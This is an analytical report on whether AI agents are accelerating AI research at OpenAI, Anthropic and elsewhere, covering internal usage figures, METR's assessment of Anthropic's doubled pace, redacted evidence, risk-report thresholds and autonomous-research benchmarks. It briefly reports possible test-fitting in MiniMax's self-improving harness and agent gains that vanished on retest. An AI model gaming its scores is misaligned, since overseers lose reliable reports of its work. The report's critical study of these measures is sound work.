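| Agent-workdays per human workday | Hours that agents run | Slower agents or more failed attempts |
| Inference per researcher | Tokens, at the prices customers pay | Longer outputs or a more expensive model |
| Researchers running four or more agents at once | Daily peaks, including agents started by other agents | An agent that splits one task among several helpers |
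| Experiments per active experimenter | Experiments run | More computing power or smaller experiments |
| Success rate | Tasks with a known outcome, as judged by an AI classifier | Researchers handing over easier tasks |

In August 2026, the number of experiments per person at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Codex use grew over the same period, but OpenAI notes that its computing power did too, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the extra experiments were due to agents. More experiments also help only if someone chooses useful ones and interprets the results correctly.

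More convincing evidence comes from where OpenAI's researchers get help when their experiments break. They used to ask other teams, but posts in one of the main channels for such questions have declined, and to OpenAI's knowledge the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. The researchers changed whom they asked for help, which suggests that the agents' answers were good enough to use. But this is evidence about only one bottleneck, and OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of research to grow as fast as its usage figures.

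### How often the agents succeed, and with how much help

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex work. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

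This makes the success rate hard to compare with METR's time horizon, which measures agents working alone. Suppose, for illustration, that agents succeeded at 70% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. If people had stepped in during more than half of those successes, agents would have completed fewer than 35% of the tasks without help. Agents might have completed some of the others without the intervention, which can be a small hint or a change of mind by the researcher. But a company that wanted to remove the researcher could not assume a 70% success rate.

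The classifier also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it probably excludes open-ended research more often than other work. It is clear whether an agent has repaired a crashed training run, for example, but it may be months before anyone can check an agent's recommendation to abandon a line of research.

OpenAI measured what its agents work on by sorting the tokens they produced into Epoch AI's six phases of AI R&D. All categories grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest in January. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

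Token counts understate planning, because a decision to stop a project can fit in one sentence while the code for a single experiment may fill hundreds of lines. Agents could make most of the decisions even if planning accounted for a tiny share of tokens. OpenAI's description of the work is better evidence that people make most decisions. The company says people choose what to work on, judge ideas and results, and have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. Even the "automated research intern" that OpenAI says it has now built works on well-defined tasks under human direction.

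### How much more do Anthropic's researchers get done?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much AI increased their output on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, and the median answer was a fourfold gain. The restriction to those projects matters because AI also changes which projects people take on. Anthropic (2025) found that the 132 engineers and researchers it surveyed in August 2025 were increasingly succeeding at tasks outside their usual expertise. Someone who had never built a website might be ten times faster with Claude, but without Claude would probably have asked a colleague or done something else.

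Even when a survey question is worded carefully, respondents have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and people are bad at this. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI explains part of the error and is less of a problem at Anthropic, but the company cites METR's research as a reason to discount its own figure.

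METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, used in the company's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that its results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. The March survey had a reasonable number of respondents, but a larger sample can't correct an error that most respondents share.

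A researcher who works four times as fast does not necessarily get results four times as fast. Suppose writing an experiment takes two hours instead of eight, and the experiment then runs for 48 hours. The result arrives after 50 hours instead of 56, about 11% sooner. The researcher can use the time saved to prepare other experiments, but those need computing power too.

### What eight times as much code implies

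The quantity that the survey tried to capture is labour uplift, or how many times more work a researcher gets done in the same time with AI than without it. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated it without asking anyone how productive they felt. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that each engineer was merging 8 times as many lines of code, and used a standard economic model:

research output = *c*^β × *w*^(1 − β)

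Here *c* is the amount of code, *w* is the amount of all other work, such as thinking and writing, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor of 8 and nothing else changes, research output grows by a factor of 8^β. Kwa assumes researchers used to spend half their time coding, so output grows by a factor of about 2.8.

The answer depends heavily on that assumption. The uplift would be 1.7 if coding took a quarter of researchers' time and 4.8 if it took three quarters. The model would match the survey's fourfold estimate if coding took two thirds of their time, or if it took half and AI had also doubled the amount of other work they did.

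The estimated uplift is similar whether or not extra code is valuable without more ideas. Kwa tested this with a more general model in which code and other work can complement or replace each other to varying degrees. If extra code had little value, researchers would spend less time on it, so they could have produced 8 times as much only if AI had made coding much faster, about 23 times as fast in one of Kwa's cases. That would free enough time for other work to give an uplift of about 2.75. If code could easily replace other work, the uplift would be about 2.9.

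The model assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. If writing code with agents is fun, they may produce a lot of code that barely helps their research. Kwa mentions a tool at METR that nobody would have written by hand, which draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Agents may also use more lines for the same job. Developers in METR's 2025 experiment wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Correcting for the extra lines, and for the likelihood that AI speeds up unimportant code the most, lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1.

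Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion. The estimate is still useful because it shows what someone would have to assume to get a much higher or lower figure. Anthropic could settle some of the dispute by publishing how its researchers now divide their time.

Labour uplift also differs from the speed of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as labour. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was still "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress, although its staff had reported a fourfold gain in output a month earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later estimated that this pace had roughly doubled.

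### What does it mean that Claude leads 26% of the research?

Anthropic's later measure grades the work itself. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed an R&D Automation Index that other companies could also publish. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean programming forum, gives the results for August 2026:

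| Claude's role | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|
| Works fully autonomously | 0% |
| Leads | 26% |
| Collaborates or does more | Over 90%, including the 26% |

Claude therefore collaborated on about two thirds of the work without leading it. The zero in the first row means Anthropic found no part of its AI R&D in which Claude worked entirely on its own. The "leads" grade resembles level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person still approves the work.

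The 26% figure does not measure a gain in speed. If the work that Claude leads had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, with all else unchanged, the same people would work 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. In practice, supervision takes time, which lowers the gain, and Claude's help on other tasks raises it. The index could also rise if Anthropic did more of the kinds of work that Claude leads.

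A language model does the grading, so outsiders would need to check its judgments as well as the definitions. Park notes that this could involve independent evaluators or another company's model. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, so they can monitor these measures.

According to the same publication, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most heavily used internal platform. During one week in July, safety research received 6% of the computing power used for AI R&D, but 12% of the part used for AI-led work. By that measure, Claude was leading a larger share of safety research than of other AI R&D.

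The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecast and notes that it agrees with other methods. The forecast is still speculative, because a company can hand over the easiest work first, so progress on the first quarter of the work may be weak evidence of how quickly the last quarter will follow. Full automation would also require growth in a category that stood at zero in August.

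### Can Claude choose the next step?

Judgment is the work most likely to remain with people, and Anthropic has tested a small part of it. It collected 129 moments, from real sessions in early 2026, when a researcher took a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether each suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

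Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. For 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

How well the models would do over a whole project depends on how often researchers go wrong. If one moment in ten were a detour, a model that won 64% of those and 20% of the rest would have the better suggestion about 24% of the time. Such a model could be a valuable adviser if someone can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, but it would not yet be a better researcher. The judge is also a Claude model and may rate suggestions that resemble its own more highly. The test covers the next step within an investigation, but people chose what to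 investigate.

### Models that worked on their own development

Unlike company-wide averages, three announcements describe what AI did in building particular models. In each, an AI system automated a different step in developing itself or a related model.

OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026, as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Early versions helped the team debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Researchers used Codex to monitor the training run and look for patterns in the model's behaviour. Engineers used it to find faults in the harness and adjust the number of chips serving the model as demand changed.

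Most of these jobs belong to the phases that Epoch AI calls Run and Analyze. They resemble the case at Anthropic where Claude found the setting that was crashing training jobs. An unfinished version of a model can be very useful for this work because it is available while the final version is still in training. But people decided to train the model and directed the project, so "creating itself" means that the model helped with a human project.

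AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, automated the search for faster code. People supply a starting program and a second program that scores changed versions of it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the scoring program tests them, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. The system can try many ideas because no person has to judge each one.

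AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. On average, the rule recovers otherwise idle capacity equal to 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the whole training by 1%. The second result is the clearer case of a model helping to build its successors, because the Gemini models in AlphaEvolve found an improvement that Google then used to train Gemini models.

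Making the calculation 23% faster cut training time by only 1% because the calculation was a small part of training, an example of Amdahl's law. A calculation that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% saving overall implies that it had accounted for only about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5%. Saving 1% is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but for progress to build on itself, each new model would have to keep finding further savings. AlphaEvolve's method also works only where a program can score the result, so it could not decide what the next Gemini model should be good at.

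The Chinese company MiniMax made a broader claim in March 2026, reporting that its M2.7 model could handle 30% to 50% of the workflow of one of its research teams. The team works on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which then helps to review earlier work, prepare data, start the experiment, read the logs and fix the code. People join in for the important decisions. MiniMax's figure is a share of a workflow, so it has the same limits as Anthropic's 26%, and nothing suggests that the two companies counted in the same way.

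MiniMax also had M2.7 work without human help to improve a harness for programming tasks. In each of more than 100 rounds, the model studied failures, changed the harness, ran the tests and kept or reversed the change. It found better settings for generating text, wrote more specific working instructions and added a check for agents stuck in a loop. Performance on the company's internal tests rose by 30%.

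This is a closed cycle of improvement in a narrow sense, because it ran without a person approving each round. But the model changed only the software around it, not the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The process also selected changes by their test scores, so part of the 30% may reflect a better fit to those tests and not carry over to new tasks.

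## Is AI already making AI progress faster?

Agents can do a quarter of a company's research without making its models improve any faster, because researchers may spend the time they save on experiments that lead nowhere or on waiting for chips. Finding out whether AI has sped up progress requires tracking the models' abilities over time and then working out why the pace changed. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. The public evidence for the speedup is much better than the public evidence that AI was the main cause.

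### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, headcount, staff surveys and records of AI use. Anthropic also gave them data on training compute (the computing power used to train models) and on both main stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows. METR also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

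METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

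METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR writes that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, a situation METR calls less than ideal.

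### How a slope becomes an acceleration factor

The main measure that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score by assuming that results follow a curve of this kind:

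benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the curve to all the results at once puts every model's *C* on the same scale, even if two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

METR plotted these values against time and compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025. The acceleration factor, which is the recent slope divided by the earlier one, was 1.9. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and puts the recent trend for Anthropic's models at about 29 points a year. That implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

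A point on this scale has no everyday meaning, but dprkay notes that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. For example, if a company's time horizon had been doubling every eight months, a slope twice as steep would mean it doubled every four months.

### How solid is the factor of two?

METR's estimate changes a good deal with the analysis:

| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
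|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Brinsa reports that the factor ranges from 1.1 (almost no speed-up) to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and that most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

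METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The figure falls outside the 95% interval, which is a good reason not to treat that interval as the full range of uncertainty.

Anthropic may also have made one big leap and then continued at its old pace. Suppose its models had been gaining 15 points a year, then gained an extra 12 at once from an unusually good model. After a year they would be 27 points above where they started, and progress would look 1.8 times as fast as before. After two years they would be 42 points up, and the apparent speedup would fall to 1.4 times, whereas a lasting change of pace would keep it at 1.8.

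Claude Mythos Preview scored so well that, as Mowshowitz concedes, a single jump could explain the data from public models alone. METR's chart adds newer internal models, each dated from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, and they make a lasting change of pace look more likely. The published estimates have also risen with newer models, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in that for a later Haiku model and then 1.9. If there had been only a single jump, with no change of pace, the estimates should have fallen.

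The two explanations can both be right. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one. The figure rose to 1.69 when the new trend started ten weeks after employees got an early version of that model, which gave it time to affect their research. dprkay suspects the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double.

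The baseline probably raises the estimate, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the newest models, a problem that also affects METR's time horizons.

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, the kind in most benchmarks, and says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. In its November update on time horizons, models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment, so a doubled pace of improvement on AECI may not mean that models are improving twice as fast at choosing research projects or designing evaluations.

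Most of METR's team settled on a factor of about two. They used the redacted evidence as well as AECI, so the public chart shows only part of their evidence. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its estimate upward.

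### Is AI the cause?

METR's best guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, they would be improving at about 1.2 times that rate without AI's help. METR thinks other factors mattered a good deal when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

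The published evidence for the 80% figure is thin. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer was that the best internal model made people about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic's staff also did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one thought it was probably the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

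Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the material Anthropic redacted, which Cotra says includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with the current pace. Cotra also calculates that researchers would have to work several times as fast for overall progress to double. This fits the Slack polls better than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March.

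METR is much more confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training runs did not cause the acceleration. This was the obvious alternative explanation, because a company can usually make a better model by using more computing power to train it, but METR saw the internal figures and ruled it out.

A month later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same computing power. He added that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were ahead of every earlier model, and that outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

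These figures make it harder to attribute the year's progress to enormous training runs, though "most" allows for exceptions. dprkay finds it hard not to assume that training compute jumped with Mythos Preview, given how far ahead it was of Claude Opus 4.7. But dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview's training compute may have been on trend, and Opus 4.7's well below trend.

Kaplan does not say who or what made the algorithmic progress, so people may have found the better methods, with or without help from agents. Kaplan also says computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A company could keep its final training runs fairly small and still speed up by running many more experiments, and some of that gain would have come without agents.

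### Did Anthropic just catch up with OpenAI?

The most specific challenge to METR's explanation concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts opened in 2024, that this training could explain the whole speed-up at Anthropic.

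The best ECI score held by any company at a given time began rising roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's models were responsible. Anthropic's models did not speed up then. Their growth roughly doubled a year later, in late 2025, which ordinary ECI scores show without any internal data. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount, with roughly steady progress before and after. The best score is not rising four times as fast as before 2024, as it should be if reasoning models had doubled the pace of the whole field and AI-assisted research had then doubled it again.

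Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were not yet good enough to help much. nostalgebraist questions whether Anthropic's very similar speed-up needs a different explanation, since Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

Those benefits can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 did about equally well at the end of pretraining, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. It came out in April, so it covers only the first half of the period that METR studied.

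METR already accepts part of the objection, since it thinks factors other than AI were important in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then. METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can get more from the same computing power by using it for a better kind of training. Anthropic's newer internal models don't settle it either, because they make a lasting change of pace more likely than a jump, and nostalgebraist also describes a lasting change.

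The timing is some evidence against nostalgebraist's objection. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's chart turns upward. The objection therefore holds only if Anthropic began this training early but scaled it up late. That is possible, and METR may have seen data that would settle it, but outsiders have not.

Future scores should help distinguish the two explanations. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the slope should keep getting steeper. If reasoning training gave a one-time boost, the slope should stay where it is, or fall once companies can no longer shift much more of their computing power to reinforcement learning. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share may already be too high to double again. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in the year, predicted this kind of slowdown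 for 2026 or 2027. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

METR's November figures still imply that time horizons were growing roughly tenfold a year. The predicted slowdown had not happened by then, but growth was not noticeably faster than at the start of the year either. That fits nostalgebraist's account slightly better than METR's, although time horizons for the newest models are very uncertain and the trend covers every company's models, not only Anthropic's.

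### Is OpenAI speeding up too?

The pseudonymous commenter Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic, they should be having a similar effect at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good. Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's internal data from November count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens as in July, and the amount of code per person had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing.

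A flat number of experiments suggests that something other than writing code, perhaps computing power, now limits how many experiments researchers can run. Research may still be speeding up if they are choosing better experiments or running larger ones.

Three days later, OpenAI published data that seemed to point the other way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining. Researchers show a model text that it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity:

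perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from the company's code base. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This factor can't be compared directly with the 1.9 for Anthropic, because nobody knows how much useful ability a given drop in loss brings.

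A sudden drop in loss could also happen without help from AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Fixing the old problems, applying two years of ordinary human research and using the extra computing power could together produce such a drop. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but treats it as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

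OpenAI's ECI scores also show no break like the one in its loss. On December 5, METR suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, so better text prediction doesn't necessarily improve benchmark results by as much. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, OpenAI's data neither confirm nor refute METR's finding about Anthropic. One of OpenAI's measures shows a dramatic acceleration with a plausible human explanation, and the measure closest to AECI shows no new acceleration.

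### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover whether its models could automate research and development. METR reviewed that part of two reports in 2026. It accepted the conclusion about catastrophic risk both times, but had serious reservations about how Anthropic supported or presented its case.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk. METR objected to the weak staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6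 had automated a key field.

By August, discussion had turned to the speed-up itself. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but an overall factor above two also seemed plausible to it. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate the speed-up implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

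The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date, almost four months before the public could read METR's estimate.

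## Can agents do AI research that nobody directs?

People still choose what to research at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the pace of progress there shows how much agents help researchers, but not what agents could do alone. A more direct test is to give an agent a research problem and computing power, then leave it to work for several days. The results depend largely on how much people have decided in advance. Agents are very good at improving a score that someone else has defined, but much worse at inventing a method or deciding what evidence would answer a question.

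### Making training faster

Anthropic's training-speed task leaves the least for the agent to decide. Claude only has to make existing code run faster while it still passes fixed checks, and by April 2026 it averaged a speed-up of about 52 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Routine fixes alone can make wasteful code several times faster. Comparing Claude with a skilled person working on the same code is more informative, although the human speed-up of 4 times reflects only four to eight hours of work.

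The nanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have already removed most of the waste. It is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible until it predicts text to a set standard, using eight GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In April, METR (2026) classified every record by how original its idea was.

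Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Specialist teams built all four agents for this kind of work, and METR rated none of their ideas as deep. One agent, Station, found that the compiled program was ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. Human contributors, by contrast, invented the Muon optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's numbers during training that companies later used in much larger models such as Kimi K2.

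Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, since recent human records look much the same. Shallow ideas are also valuable. Together with moderate ones, they made training about 21 times faster, while deeper ideas contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. The bigger problem is that nobody outside the four teams knows how many attempts failed, how much people steered the agents or how much computing power they used.

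In July, METR (2026) avoided that problem by running agents on the contest itself. It compared the agents' gains with the gains the same money would buy in human work, and called the budget at which they are equal the agent's "expenditure horizon". The agent achieves more than people for the same money only below that budget. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

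The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but by METR's estimate of human costs, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to a gain of only 1.2%. Spending more on the agents helped little. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and eventually run out of them, while people keep finding other kinds.

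### How close can agents get to the human record?

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a much larger test from August 2026. The AI company made 153 runs with 18 models and let the most promising ones continue, in one case for more than eight days. The agents had no internet access. In this version of the contest, the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target, and lower is better. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. A model that reached 2,726 steps therefore closed this share of the gap:

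(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 82%

| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

These are each model's best results, usually from at least three runs. After a day, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, or 8% of the gap. The difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 therefore means little, but Fable 5's lead is too large to dismiss as luck.

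None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same useful ideas, all similar to ones in published research, and the stronger models tested them more carefully. Results vary randomly between training runs, so a single run can hide a small improvement. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one bad run, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the program. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that improved the result together, though each made it worse alone.

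METR's agents started near the human record and gained very little, while Prime Intellect's started well behind it and the best one nearly caught up. This suggests that agents find it much easier to match progress people have already made than to go beyond it. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different scores and only some of the same models. Prime Intellect also cites a test by the company Intology in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress, so starting behind the record does not guarantee a large gain.

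### Agents that train another model

After a model has learned to predict text, developers post-train it to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the PostTrainBench benchmark, agents have a fixed time to post-train small language models, and a program then scores the models on question-answering tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to a note on the GPT-5.5 entry, a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early. The paper also cites a more open-ended experiment by the group AI Village, in which a main cause of failure was that agents chose poor training data.

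In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. The Decoder reported that Sol did this autonomously from "a fairly underspecified prompt". This is closer to AI building AI than any benchmark, because OpenAI released Luna as a product. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the models does not mention Sol's contribution, which leaves outsiders little way to judge how much of the work Sol did without human direction. Sol also did not build a better successor, since Luna is the weaker model (it closed 26% of the gap in Prime Intellect's contest).

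### Choosing the method for a given problem

Agents had more freedom in an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and shared findings with one another.

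The experiment used two small models from the Qwen family, a teacher with about 0.5 billion adjustable numbers and a student with about 4 billion. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct answers instead of the teacher's. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that recovers a quarter of the gap gets 65% right.

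Two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. According to Anthropic, this took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in about 112 hours, so the agents worked about seven times as long but were still cheap compared with skilled researchers.

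The result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those in Anthropic's products. The agents could score every attempt, so they may have found methods that suited these two models and these questions particularly well. The score also requires correct answers to the test questions. The problem is important because of cases where people could not supply reliable answers, and in those cases an agent would have no such score to work towards. Wen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical, which is fair for problems that already have a numerical score.

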